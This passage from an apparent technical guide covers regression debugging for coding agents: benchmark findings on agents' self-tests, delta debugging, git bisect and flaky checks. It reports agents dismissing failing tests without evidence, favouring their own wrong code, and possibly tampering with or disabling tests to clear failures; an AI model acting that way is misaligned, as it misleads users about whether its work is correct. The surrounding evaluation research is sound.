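Agents seldom follow even the first steps of this procedure. Wang and colleagues counted 321 dismissed failures in the FeatureArc runs, and agents had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of them. Hunyuan 4 Preview, a model from Wang's company, Tencent, ended 46 stages with a failing test. It dismissed the failure in 44 of them and had run that check in 5. These counts come from labels that language models assigned. A human who labelled a sample without seeing the models' labels agreed with them on whether the agent had evidence in 41 of 44 dismissals, so labelling error is unlikely to explain the low rate of checking.

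An unverified dismissal can still be right. Of the stages that ended on a failing self-test, 45% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, but this is not necessarily the share of dismissals that were right. Those hidden tests can pass while something old is broken, and the agent's failing test may have contained a wrong expectation. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, those that ended on a failing test of their own passed the hidden tests 47.9% of the time, against 52.9% for those that ended on a passing one. An agent's own test results are therefore weak evidence of whether it has built the feature correctly. A baseline run shows only whether this particular failure was there before the stage began.

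Reading the code is a poor substitute for running it. Cuadron and Gupta showed ten models finished implementations, half of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The models were right 53% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. Seven of the ten accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the other three, which were stricter, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The models could write and run their own tests during these reviews, but this hardly helped. An agent that decides from the code alone that a failure "can't be related" to its change makes a similar judgement, probably with a bias in favour of its own work. The three stricter models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of other models' wrong ones.

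### Faults that the baseline already contains

A baseline run can correctly show that a failure is older than the current task and still mislead the agent about who caused it. In FeatureArc, each stage after the first starts from the code the agent produced in the previous one. A bug the agent introduces in the first stage is therefore pre-existing in the second, and an agent that leaves pre-existing failures alone won't fix its own mistake.

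Wang and colleagues found that errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the failures in later stages and fully explained 47.1% of them. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, which suggests that detection is a bigger obstacle than repair. Agents passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a successful stage, but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. Task difficulty probably accounts for part of this gap, because an agent that fails one stage of a hard task tends to fail the next. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the pass rate was still 72.6% after a success and 29.0% after a failure, though the agents that had passed the previous stage may simply have been stronger.

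In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this last difficulty by giving the same agent the same task from two starting points. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agent attempted the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once on code where the projects' developers had made the earlier changes and once on code where it had made them itself.

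Over 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code. The gap grew to 14.0 points if all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed some of those earlier tests, and only 1.9% of the tasks that began from these failing starting points ended with every test passing. In one sequence, the code an agent wrote for the first task split its input into lines incorrectly. The agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code, but failed when it started from its own code because it reused the faulty logic.

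Pan and colleagues found no sign that the gap arose because agents' code is harder to extend even when it works. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1. Cuadron and Gupta found much the same on BOBA-Bench, where agents that built on their own verified code did on average 1 point worse, and at most 4 points worse, than agents that built on human code.

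So faults in the starting code seem to cause the harm, whoever wrote the code. BOBA-Bench shows how this harm builds up over a long series of requests. It has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from 140 projects, and the agent starts each request in a fresh conversation. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. Agents completed 51% of the chains on average, and only 39% without missing a request or breaking a passing test along the way. On developers' code, the same models completed about 95% of single requests.

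Within a chain, agents fail roughly twice as often on broken code, and their failure rate keeps rising as faults accumulate. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on the benchmark, passed the next request 96.5% of the time when no earlier request was failing, 93.6% when one was failing and 78.1% when three or more were. Again, some of the difference comes from harder requests following each other, but agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' code.

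These results support running the full test suite before the first edit. The agent then knows which checks passed at the start, so it can't later mistake an old failure for its own, or the reverse. But the run can only show that the baseline is good for the tests the agent can see. In all three benchmarks the tests that failed were hidden, so an agent could have seen every visible test pass on the starting code and still have built on a broken feature. To find the hidden faults, the agent would have had to write new tests from the earlier requests. FeatureArc agents could have done this, because each worked through a whole feature in one continuous session, but their tests rarely went back to earlier stages. BOBA-Bench agents couldn't, because nobody showed them the earlier requests again.

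BOBA-Bench's grader solves the moving baseline problem by keeping two lists of tests. At each request, it runs the same tests on the code the agent received and the code the agent submitted. Tests that passed on the received code are *protected*, and the grader records a regression if one of them fails on the submitted code. The tests for the new request are *fixable*, as are tests from earlier requests that already failed on the received code. The agent completes the request only if all the fixable tests pass. The grader removes an old test from the lists only if the developers later changed the behaviour it checks.

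This approach combines a regression-relative rule for what already works with an absolute rule for what someone has asked for, so an agent can't get rid of a failed requirement by waiting until it counts as pre-existing. Anything other than a pass counts as a failure, including a deleted, skipped or crashing test, so the agent also can't lower its number of failures by disabling tests.

Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents a little of this information. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one round of repairs. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. Once an agent had repaired a fault, it did as well on the next request as if the fault had never been there. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message had no such benefit, so the improvement came from the verdict.

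The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points. This isn't surprising, because the agent knew that something was wrong but not what, and had to guess what to edit. Naming the failing tests helps more. For the two models on which Cuadron and Gupta tested this, naming them once achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Comparing with the baseline again after each repair would also catch the newly broken tests.

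False alarms did fairly little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the needless repair rounds left the work passing. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, though rejecting every second one removed most of the gain from the messages. This suggests that an agent without a baseline result should lean towards treating a failure as its own and investigating it. However, these false alarms were about work that already passed, so an agent that looked again could leave it alone. An agent that has to clear a failure caused by a dead server has no honest way to succeed, and may start tampering with the test.

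### Why the two regression rates differ

Cuadron and Gupta report a much higher regression rate than Wang and colleagues, mostly because the two studies counted different things. FeatureArc has two measures that fall in between.

| Measure | Which runs it covers | What counts as a regression | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench regression rate | All attempts | Any passing test breaks during the 20 requests, even if the agent later repairs it | 23–43%, depending on the model |
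| FeatureArc, existing behaviour | All runs | A test of the project's original behaviour fails on the final code | 11.1% |
| FeatureArc, in-chain | Runs in which every stage passed its new tests when the agent finished it | A test of the new feature fails on the final code | 7.3% |
| FeatureArc, pure | Runs in which the final code passes all tests of the new feature | A test of the project's original behaviour fails on the final code | 3.3% |

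The runs that the pure rate leaves out probably have the most collateral damage, since including them more than triples the rate of broken original behaviour.

The length of the series matters as well. If each request has the same independent chance $q$ of breaking something, the chance of at least one regression in $n$ requests is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $n = 20$, BOBA-Bench's rates of 23% and 43% correspond to $q$ of about 1.3% and 2.8% per request. A FeatureArc task averages 3.6 stages, and over that length the same values of $q$ would give a regression in roughly 5% to 10% of runs. FeatureArc's in-chain rate of 7.3% is within this range. The match is rough, because the two studies count different tests and breakages are unlikely to be independent, but it shows that FeatureArc's lower numbers could occur even if agents were no more careful there.

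Memory may also be a factor. A FeatureArc agent works in a single session and has already read the earlier requirements, so it may remember what it must not break. A BOBA-Bench agent sees only the new request and the code, so its instructions don't identify which behaviour from earlier requests it must preserve.

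## Finding the responsible changes with delta debugging

If only a few changes separate the failing state from a known-good baseline, an agent can read them. But a merge or a library upgrade can bring in thousands of changes, and a failure may occur only when two individually harmless changes are combined. Delta debugging handles these cases by running the check on versions of the program that contain only some of the changes.

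### Three possible results

Zeller describes the situation with a set of changes $C = \{\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_n\}$. Applying none of them gives yesterday's program, which works. Applying all of them gives today's program, which fails. Applying any other subset gives a program that may never have existed before, and a check on it can have three results:

- *Pass* means that the program runs and the failure doesn't occur.
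- *Fail* means that the failure under investigation occurs.
- *Unresolved* means that the check can't tell, for example because the program doesn't compile.

The goal is a small subset that still fails. Trying every subset is hopeless, since even 20 changes have more than a million subsets. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, therefore aim for a *1-minimal* set, which fails as a whole but stops failing if the agent removes any single change:

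$$\text{test}(c) = \text{fail}, \quad \text{and} \quad \text{test}(c \setminus \{\delta\}) \neq \text{fail} \ \text{ for every } \delta \in c$$

Confirming that no single change can be removed without losing the failure takes only one test per remaining change. A smaller failing set may still exist, because removing two changes together can preserve the failure even when removing either one alone does not.

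### The ddmin algorithm

Zeller and Hildebrandt's algorithm, *ddmin*, starts from the full failing set and shrinks it in four steps.

1. Split the current set into $k$ parts of roughly equal size, starting with $k = 2$.
2. Test each part on its own. If one fails, keep only that part and go back to step 1 with $k = 2$.
3. Otherwise, test each complement, which is the current set without one of the parts. If a complement fails, keep it, lower $k$ by one (but not below 2) and go back to step 1.
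4. Otherwise, double $k$, up to the number of changes left, and go back to step 1. If every part is already a single change, stop.

Suppose there are eight changes to a web shop. Change 3 lets customers leave their postcode blank, and change 6 uses the postcode to look up a delivery zone. Together they crash the server when the postcode is blank. Either change alone is harmless, and the other six are irrelevant. If the algorithm never repeats a test, it runs as follows.

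| Test | Changes applied | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} | Both pass | Split into four parts |
| 3–6 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} | All pass | Try the complements |
| 7 | {3,4,5,6,7,8} | Fail | Drop 1 and 2 |
| 8 | {3,4,7,8} | Pass | Keep 5 and 6 for now |
| 9 | {3,4,5,6} | Fail | Drop 7 and 8, then split into single changes |
| 10–13 | {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} | All pass | Try the complements |
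| 14 | {4,5,6} | Pass | Keep 3 |
| 15 | {3,5,6} | Fail | Drop 4 |
| 16 | {3,6} | Fail | Drop 5 |

Changes 3 and 6 each passed alone in tests 10 and 13, so the algorithm can't remove either of them, and it stops.

An agent could skip half of these tests if the changes are *monotone*, meaning that every subset of a passing set also passes. Tests 3–6 and 10–13 all ran on subsets of the two halves that had already passed, so the agent would need only eight tests.

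Zeller's original 1999 algorithm finds the same pair in seven tests. When both halves pass, it searches each half separately while keeping the other half applied. However, *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) recommends ddmin as a general replacement, because the extended version of the 1999 algorithm that handles unresolved tests doesn't guarantee a 1-minimal result.

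### Minimizing a failure and isolating a difference

ddmin *minimizes* the failing set. An agent can also *isolate* a difference, which means looking for two nearly identical sets, one that passes and one that fails. To do this, it adds changes to the passing set as well as removing them from the failing set.

In the web shop, the agent starts with no changes as its passing set and all eight as its failing set. It tests {1,2,3,4}, which passes and becomes the new passing set. Then it tests {1,2,3,4,5,6}, which fails and becomes the new failing set. Finally it tests {1,2,3,4,5}, which passes. The two sets now differ only by change 6, after three tests instead of 16.

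The answer is correct but incomplete. Adding change 6 triggers the crash only because change 3 is already in the passing set. If the agent had started with {5,6,7,8}, it would have isolated change 3 instead. An agent that looks only at the isolated change could miss half the interaction, so it should keep the passing set as context.

That context can also be useful because it holds changes that the program needs in order to run. The Debugging Book, Zeller's online textbook, gives the example of a function that strips HTML tags from text. A new version also strips ordinary quotation marks by mistake. Of the four changes in the new version, minimizing leaves two, a line that creates a variable called `quote` and a faulty condition that uses it. The first line is correct, but the program crashes without it. Isolating moves that line into the passing set and leaves only the faulty condition.

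Both methods also work on a program's input. Zeller and Hildebrandt had a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when they printed it. Treating each line of the page as a change, ddmin cut 896 lines to one in 57 tests, then shortened that line to the tag `<SELECT>` in 26 more. Isolating took only seven tests on the same line, but it singled out the opening `<`, since the page no longer contains a tag without it, and that is much less helpful in a bug report than `<SELECT>`.

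### The number of tests

In the best case, a single change causes the failure and every set that contains it fails. ddmin then works like a binary search and needs at most $2\log_2 n$ tests for $n$ changes, because each halving takes one or two tests. Cleve and Zeller give $\log_2 n$, which applies if the first half tested fails at every step.

The worst case has two phases. In the first, every test is unresolved until the parts are single changes, which takes $4n$ tests. In the second, each round removes only one change, and only on its last test. The total is

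$$4n + \big[2(n-1) + 2(n-2) + \cdots + 2\big] = 4n + (n^2 - n) = n^2 + 3n$$

For eight changes, this gives a range from 6 tests to 88.

The number of tests can vary widely in practice, as Zeller and Hildebrandt found when they fed a million random characters to several Unix programs. For a crash in the plotting program CRTPLOT, ddmin needed 24 tests to reduce the input to a single character. For a crash in FLEX, which generates text scanners, it reached 2,122 characters after 494 tests, then took more than 10,000 more to remove one more character. An agent should therefore stop when progress stalls, because the failing set it has by then already reproduces the failure and the last few reductions may not be worth the extra tests.

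### When the assumptions fail

A set of changes is *consistent* if every subset gives a pass or a fail. Code changes often aren't consistent because they depend on each other. Suppose that in the web shop, change 4 renames a function and change 5 updates the only line that calls it. Any version with just one of the two doesn't compile. If the agent then reruns ddmin, it gets {3,4,5,6} after 17 tests. The result is 1-minimal, since removing 4 or 5 alone breaks the build, but it is twice as large as necessary. Treating changes 4 and 5 as a single change solves the problem.

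Monotonicity fails when one change hides the effect of another. Suppose now that change 3 causes a crash by itself, change 2 hides the crash, and change 7 stops change 2 from hiding it. Plain ddmin, whose guarantee doesn't depend on monotonicity, finds change 3 in five tests. An agent that uses the monotonicity shortcut sees {1,2,3,4} pass and concludes that {3,4} and {3} must pass too, so it never tests them. It runs seven tests and returns {3,8}, although change 8 has nothing to do with the crash.

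Zeller's 1999 algorithm also assumes that a failure has only one cause. If two unrelated changes each cause it, the search returns one of them. The agent then has to undo that change and search again for the other.

An unreliable check does more damage. If test 3 in the table fails by chance, ddmin keeps changes 1 and 2 and discards the other six, including the two that matter, 3 and 6. Twelve of the 16 tests should pass, and a chance failure in any of them would lose one or both of those changes. If each of the twelve has a 1% chance of failing wrongly, this happens in about 11% of searches. Because ddmin discards changes only after a fail, the agent needs to repeat only the tests that fail, and there should be just four of those here. A chance pass is less serious because it can leave an irrelevant change in the result but can't remove a necessary one.

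The check also has to distinguish the original failure from other failures. When Zeller and Hildebrandt counted any crash as a failure, ddmin reduced a 1,000-character input for the text formatter NROFF to two characters. They then required the crash to happen at the same place in the program, through the same chain of function calls, and marked other crashes as unresolved. The smallest input was then 60 characters, so the two-character input had triggered a different bug. A coding agent that counts every error as a failure could likewise end up with a set of changes that merely doesn't compile. Its check should compare the error message with the original one.

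### The GDB case

Zeller tried delta debugging on a problem of his own. After he upgraded the GNU debugger, GDB, from version 4.16 to 4.17, arguments that he entered in DDD, his graphical front end, no longer reached the program he was debugging. The new release had changed 178,000 lines, and he had no record of the individual commits. His tool, WYNOT (short for "Worked Yesterday, Not Today"), therefore divided the difference into 8,721 blocks separated by at least two unchanged lines.

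Most combinations of these blocks didn't compile. Nearly all of the first 457 tests were unresolved, and WYNOT kept splitting the changes into smaller parts. In test 458, a part with only 36 changes failed, and 12 more tests narrowed it down to one line. That line had changed the word "arguments" to "argument list" in a message. DDD read GDB's messages to find the arguments and couldn't parse the new wording. The change was responsible for the failure, although the new message was good English. Zeller reversed the change to get DDD working again, and DDD was later updated to handle the new wording.

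The 1999 paper's abstract gives the search time as "a few hours", but both GDB runs described in the paper took much longer. Cleve and Zeller later reported times from a faster computer.

| Grouping of the changes | Tests | Time | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 470 | 48 hours | 200 MHz, 1999 |
| By directory, file and shared names | 289 | 20 hours | 200 MHz, 1999 |
| Random | 470 | About 25 hours, at 190 seconds per test | 500 MHz, 2000 |
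| By location and function | 97 | About 4 hours | 500 MHz, 2000 |

Only the 97-test run fits the phrase "a few hours". Cleve and Zeller reported it a year after the original paper. The faster computer roughly halved the time, and better grouping cut the number of tests by almost 80%.

Grouping helps because changes to the same function are more likely to compile together. In the 289-test run, WYNOT also read the compiler's error messages after a failed build, added any changes that mentioned the names in those messages, and tried again. A coding agent could probably do this better than WYNOT, since it can often tell from the code which changes belong together.

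The worst-case formula gives about 76 million tests for 8,721 changes, or more than 450 years at 190 seconds each, so even the random grouping did far better than the worst case. Random grouping would still be too slow for many agents. Google's FlowAgent could run only nine tests of that length within its 30-minute limit. Delta debugging suits an agent best when each test takes seconds and a script can run the whole search in one tool call.

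A version history makes the search much easier. One release of DDD itself crashed when a user gave it the name of a nonexistent file. That release differed from a working one by 344 textual changes, and WYNOT found the responsible change in 31 tests with random grouping. When Zeller grouped the changes by date and assumed that each one depended on all earlier ones, WYNOT needed 12 tests. With the changes in a fixed order, delta debugging becomes a binary search over the project's history.

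### Skipping tests on probability

An agent usually doesn't know in advance whether its changes are monotone. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, estimate this during the search with a score $M$, which starts at 0. Whenever a new set fails, the method checks earlier tests of larger sets that contain it. If any of those sets didn't fail, that is evidence against monotonicity, and $M$ falls by one. If such sets were tested and all of them failed, $M$ rises by one.

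Before each test, the method checks whether monotonicity would rule out a failure. If so, it skips the test with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-M}}$$

This probability is 50% at the start and 88% once $M$ reaches 2. If larger sets keep passing while their subsets fail, the probability drops and the method goes back to running the tests.

Tao and Xue added the method to CHISEL, a tool that uses ddmin to shrink C programs, and compared the two versions on 30 programs. The new version ran 80.5% fewer tests on average. It took 59.2% less time, excluding the six programs on which both versions reached the three-hour limit. Its final programs were 6.7% smaller on average, nearly all because it got further on those six programs before time ran out. The new version also took 22.0% less time than ProbDD, a newer tool that estimates how likely each element is to matter, although it ran 13% more tests.

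The shortcut occasionally makes the result worse. On one program that exposes a bug in the Clang compiler, the method skipped four tests that would have failed, and its final program was 1.3% larger than CHISEL's. In one of the four cases, the larger set hadn't compiled, and the method had treated this as a pass. In the other three, the larger program worked while the smaller one triggered the bug. These are the consistency and monotonicity problems from the web shop, but they did little harm here, and the search took 63.5% less time. Tao and Xue tested the method only on shrinking programs. Changes between two versions of a project may depend on each other more, so the gains there could be different.

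### Shrinking the input before a repair

An agent can shrink a failing input even if no earlier version of the program passed the test, because shrinking requires only a smaller input that doesn't trigger the failure, often an empty one. An agent with a purely absolute objective can therefore use ddmin too.

In *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether shorter inputs help language models fix bugs. They collected 200 incorrect C++ programs from a programming contest site, each with an input on which it gives the wrong answer. The median input was larger than 1 MB. Their system, ReduceFix, has a language model write a short ddmin script for each contest problem. The script shrinks the input for up to 60 seconds, keeping only reductions on which the incorrect program and a correct one still give different answers.

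The scripts shrank the input for 95% of the bugs and removed 89.1% of it on average. When Yang and colleagues asked the same model to write a shorter failing input directly, instead of a script to search for one, it succeeded for only 40% of the bugs.

They then gave four models the program and the problem description, along with either the original failing input, the reduced one, or no failing input. The table shows how many bugs each model fixed in at least one of ten attempts.

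| Model | No input | Original input | Reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 8.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20.0% | 19.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 59.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

Yang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 53.8%, the relative gain for GLM-4-9B, which went from 13 fixed bugs to 20. The stronger models gained little from the reduced input compared with no input at all. DeepSeek-V3 fixed one more bug and Qwen-Plus four more. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models, which handle long texts better, may gain even less. The prompts with the original input averaged only 31 KB, so the models must have seen shortened versions of the largest files. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from keeping the lines that trigger the bug, which truncation can remove.

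The gain was larger in ChatRepair, an existing system that tells the model whether its fix worked and lets it try again. Replacing the original input with the reduced one raised the share of fixed bugs from 30.5% to 37.0%. Giving a model both versions didn't help. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fixed 25.5% of the bugs with the reduced input alone, but 19.0% when the prompt also contained the original.

ReduceFix needs a correct program to compare with, which someone repairing a bug normally doesn't have. For a regression, the known-good baseline can serve as that program. The agent can run the old and new code on the same input and keep shrinking that input as long as the outputs differ. This works only if the two versions should behave the same on that input, since an intended change would also make the outputs differ.

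### The risk of reducing too early

Reducing an input can hide a second bug. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that crashes on the input "abc" and, because of a separate fault, also on "ab". If the check only tests whether the program crashes, ddmin shortens "abc" to "ab". The shorter input triggers only one of the faults, so the model may write a narrow fix that leaves the other in place.

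Their system, SEDCoT, translates programs from COBOL, an old business language, into C and repairs the translations with a language model. To avoid narrow fixes, it gives the model the full failing inputs in the early rounds and reduces them only for the last round. Entin and colleagues tested the translations of 319 programs on about 500 new inputs each and measured the average share of inputs on which the C program behaved like the original.

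| Model | Without reduction | With reduction in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 47.5% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.3 | 52.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-coder | 56.8% | 66.8% |

The gains of 9 to 13 percentage points support reducing the inputs, but they don't show that the last round is the best time to do it, because no version in the comparison reduces them earlier. The argument for waiting is based on the "abc" example.

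A more precise check would also prevent the problem in that example. If the check compares where the program crashes, as in Zeller and Hildebrandt's NROFF experiment, "ab" no longer counts as the same failure and ddmin keeps "abc". Whenever an agent reduces the input, it should rerun the original input after the repair. In this case the program would still crash on "abc", and the agent would discover the second bug.

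## Searching the version history by bisection

When a project's changes have a recorded order, an agent can search them by *bisection*. It tests complete versions that developers saved, so it doesn't have to assemble new combinations of changes as ddmin does. Each result rules out about half of the remaining commits.

Number the commits $c_0, c_1, \ldots, c_n$ from oldest to newest, and suppose the check passes on $c_0$ and fails on $c_n$. If the check changed from pass to fail only once, it did so at one of the $n$ commits after $c_0$. The agent tests a commit in the middle. A fail means that the failure began there or earlier, and a pass means that it began later. Repeating this until one candidate remains takes at most

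$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

tests. With 1,000 candidates, the number left after each test is at most 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so ten tests are enough. A history of 2,000 commits needs only one more.

### Running the search with git

Git has a `bisect` command for this search. The user marks one commit as good and one as bad, and Git checks out a commit between them for testing. After each test the user enters `git bisect good` or `git bisect bad`, until Git prints the first bad commit. If a version won't build, the user can enter `git bisect skip` to have Git choose another one.

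An agent can leave the whole loop to a script, which takes only a few commands:

```
git bisect start HEAD v2.3 --
git bisect run /tmp/check.sh
git bisect reset
```

Here `HEAD` is the current, failing version and `v2.3` is a release on which the check passed. The last command returns the project to where it was before the search. The script itself can be very short:

```
#!/bin/sh
make || exit 125
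/tmp/run_invoice_test.sh
```

Git reads the script's exit code. Code 0 marks the commit as good, 125 skips it, any other code from 1 to 127 marks it as bad, and a higher code stops the search. The `make` line builds the program. Without the `exit 125` after it, the script would run the test on a program that hadn't built, git would probably mark the commit as bad, and the search could end at the commit that broke the build.

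The agent can make a similar mistake if the test is newer than the good commit. Older versions don't contain the test file, so the test runner exits with an error, and git marks the commit as bad even if the code works. The agent can avoid this by keeping a copy of the test outside the repository. The script should also compare the error message with the original one and return 125 if the program fails for some other reason. Because git replaces the project's files at every step, the search is safest in a separate folder, as with a baseline run.

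### Branches and merges

A real history usually has branches, so it may have no obvious middle commit to test. Couder (2009) explains how git chooses one in *Fighting regressions with git bisect*. Suppose commits A, B and C are on one branch and D and E are on another. F merges the two branches, and G and H follow, with the failure visible at H. Testing C would leave three candidates for the culprit (A, B and C) if it fails, or five if it passes. Testing F would leave six if it fails, or two if it passes. Git picks the commit that leaves the fewest candidates in the worst case, which here is C.

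An agent working on its own branch may use today's main branch as its known-good baseline. Suppose commit B introduced a bug before the agent's branch split off, and someone has since fixed it on the main branch. The check passes on the main branch and fails on the agent's branch. A simple search would treat everything before the split as good and wrongly identify the agent's first commit as the source of the bug. Git therefore first tests the *merge base*, the last commit the two branches share. If the merge base is bad, git stops and reports that the bug was already there and has since been fixed on the main branch.

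Sometimes the first bad commit is the merge itself. One branch may change what a function does while the other adds calls that rely on its old behavior, so each branch works on its own but the merged code fails. A branch can also contain broken commits even though the finished merge works. Git's `--first-parent` option handles this case by treating each merged branch as a single change.

### Histories that mislead the search

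Bisection assumes that the check changes from pass to fail only once. If it fails, passes and then fails again, the result depends on which commits the search happens to test. Suppose there are 16 candidates, and the check fails on commits 3 to 8, passes on 9 to 11 and fails from 12 onwards. The search tests commits 8, 4, 2 and 3 and ends at commit 3, whose bug was already fixed in commit 9. If that fix had come one commit earlier, commit 8 would have passed, and the search would have ended at commit 12.

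The check went from passing to failing at both commits, but only commit 12 started the current failure. To catch this mistake, an agent can test a few versions between the commit it found and the present. If any of them passes, the search found an older breakage, and the agent should restart it with that passing version as the good commit.

Versions that don't build tend to be consecutive, because one commit breaks the build and the repair comes many commits later. After a skip, git used to move to the next-best candidate, which was often in the same broken stretch. After two Linux developers complained, git switched to a partly random choice that is usually further away. But if the commit that introduced the bug is inside the broken stretch, git can only list the commits that might be responsible. Git's manual suggests having the script apply the missing build fix before each test and remove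 it afterwards.

The cause may also lie outside the repository. If the new date library from the earlier example broke the invoice test, every version of the project now fails it. Bisection assumes that the commit the user marked as good still passes, so it doesn't retest it. All ten tests in a 1,000-commit search then fail, and the search wrongly identifies the oldest candidate as the cause. Rerunning the good commit before the search, as one would rerun any recorded baseline, reveals the problem. If the project records its library versions in a file and the tests install exactly those versions, bisection can find the upgrade like any other change.

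### The cost of a flaky check

A flaky check can send the search to the wrong half of the history. In a ten-test search, about five tests typically land on good commits. If a good commit fails by chance 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false failure is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

The risk of a false failure depends on which commit introduced the regression. If it was the newest commit, all ten tests run on good commits and the probability rises to 40%. If it was the oldest candidate, a false failure is impossible because every test should fail anyway.

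After a false failure, the search discards all newer commits, including the real culprit. Every remaining commit is good, so later tests pass unless they also fail by chance, and the search ends at the last commit that failed. The agent can therefore detect most of these errors by rerunning the check on that commit. With a 5% false-failure rate, one rerun reduces the chance of an unnoticed wrong answer from 23% to about 1%. Git can save a log of the search, so the agent can delete the wrong entries and continue from the last correct one.

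Another option is to rerun every failing test during the search and mark a commit as bad only if all its runs fail. The table gives the results for five good and five bad commits, assuming false failures are independent.

| Failed runs needed to mark a commit as bad | Chance of a misled search | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 10 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 15.3 |
| 3 | 0.06% | 20.3 |

The second run is clearly worthwhile, but the third adds five more runs and lowers the risk by only about one percentage point. For a check with a 30% false-failure rate, three runs would still leave a 13% chance that the search goes wrong. Repeats also help less when the failures aren't independent, for example because the test machine is overloaded for an hour.

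Bisection assumes that a bad commit always fails the check. If the bug appears only sometimes, as bugs that depend on timing often do, a bad commit can pass and the search will wrongly discard the older half. The agent therefore has to rerun the check on commits that pass. If a bug shows up in 70% of runs, three runs will all miss it 2.7% of the time.

### A search that keeps its doubts

Google has this problem on a large scale because its system runs each test only at selected versions, so a new failure often has several suspect changes. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, describe a search that assigns a probability to every suspect instead of discarding half of them after each test. It also assigns a probability that none of them is the culprit and the original failure was a fluke.

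They assume that a test can fail by chance but never pass by chance, and estimate its false-failure rate $\hat{f}$ from its history. A pass at commit $i$ rules out that commit and all earlier ones. A fail at commit $i$ is certain if the culprit is $i$ or earlier, and otherwise has probability $\hat{f}$:

$$P(\text{fail at } i \mid \text{culprit } j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \le i \\ \hat{f} & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

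After each result, the algorithm updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. In its basic form, it then tests the first commit where the running total of the probabilities reaches 50%. With seven suspect commits, equal starting probabilities and $\hat{f} = 0.05$, a search could go as follows.

| Result | Commits 1–3, each | Commit 4 | Commits 5–7 and "no culprit", each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
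| Commit 4 fails | 23.8% | 23.8% | 1.2% |
| Commit 3 passes | 0% | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| Commit 4 fails again | 0% | 99.0% | 0.2% |

Ordinary bisection would have stopped after the pass at commit 3, when there was still a 17% chance that commit 4 had not caused the failure. If commit 4 had passed on its second run, the other four possibilities would have risen to 25% each, and the search could have continued among commits that ordinary bisection had discarded.

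The starting probabilities don't have to be equal. Google also considers how closely the changed files are connected to the test in the build system. A coding agent could similarly give more weight to commits that touch the files named in the error message.

Henderson and colleagues found their algorithm more accurate than ordinary bisection on more than 13,000 test breakages at Google. They also report that repeating tests in ordinary bisection eventually stops improving accuracy, while the computation required keeps rising in proportion to the number of repeats.

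Comparing error messages can replace some of these repeats. *Just-in-Time Flaky Test Detection via Abstracted Failure Symptom Matching* (2023) describes a method that compares the message from each new failure with those from past flaky failures in SAP HANA, a large commercial database system. At least 96% of the failures it labeled flaky were in fact flaky, and it used about 62% less machine time than rerunning the tests.

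Dismissing a failure just because the test has been flaky before is riskier. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) examined Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. A rule that labeled every failure of a previously flaky test as flaky had a precision of 99.8%, but flaky tests also triggered more than half of all regression faults, so an agent that followed the rule could ignore many real bugs.

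### A language model in place of the check

Bisection needs a check that runs on old versions. Sometimes no such check exists, because nobody can reproduce the bug automatically or because the old versions no longer build. A language model can then read the code and judge whether the bug is present.

Wang and Hong (2025), in *Time Travel*, put a model into git bisect. The user describes the behaviour to look for. At each step the model reads the changes between two versions, fills in a form about their likely effects and marks the commit as good or bad. A session succeeds only if every step is correct. OpenAI's o1-mini succeeded in 23 of 31 sessions (74.2%), and a version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 that Wang and Hong had trained further succeeded in 25 (80.6%).

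The sample is tiny, and the results by category add up to 26 successes for the trained model, not 25. Either way, a difference of two or three sessions is weak evidence that the training helped. The errors were less random, since o1-mini failed all eight sessions about error handling and safeguards and succeeded in all the others. If a session has five steps and errors are independent, an 80.6% success rate corresponds to being right about 96% of the time at each step. Longer searches would then be harder, with the success rate falling to 65% over ten steps.

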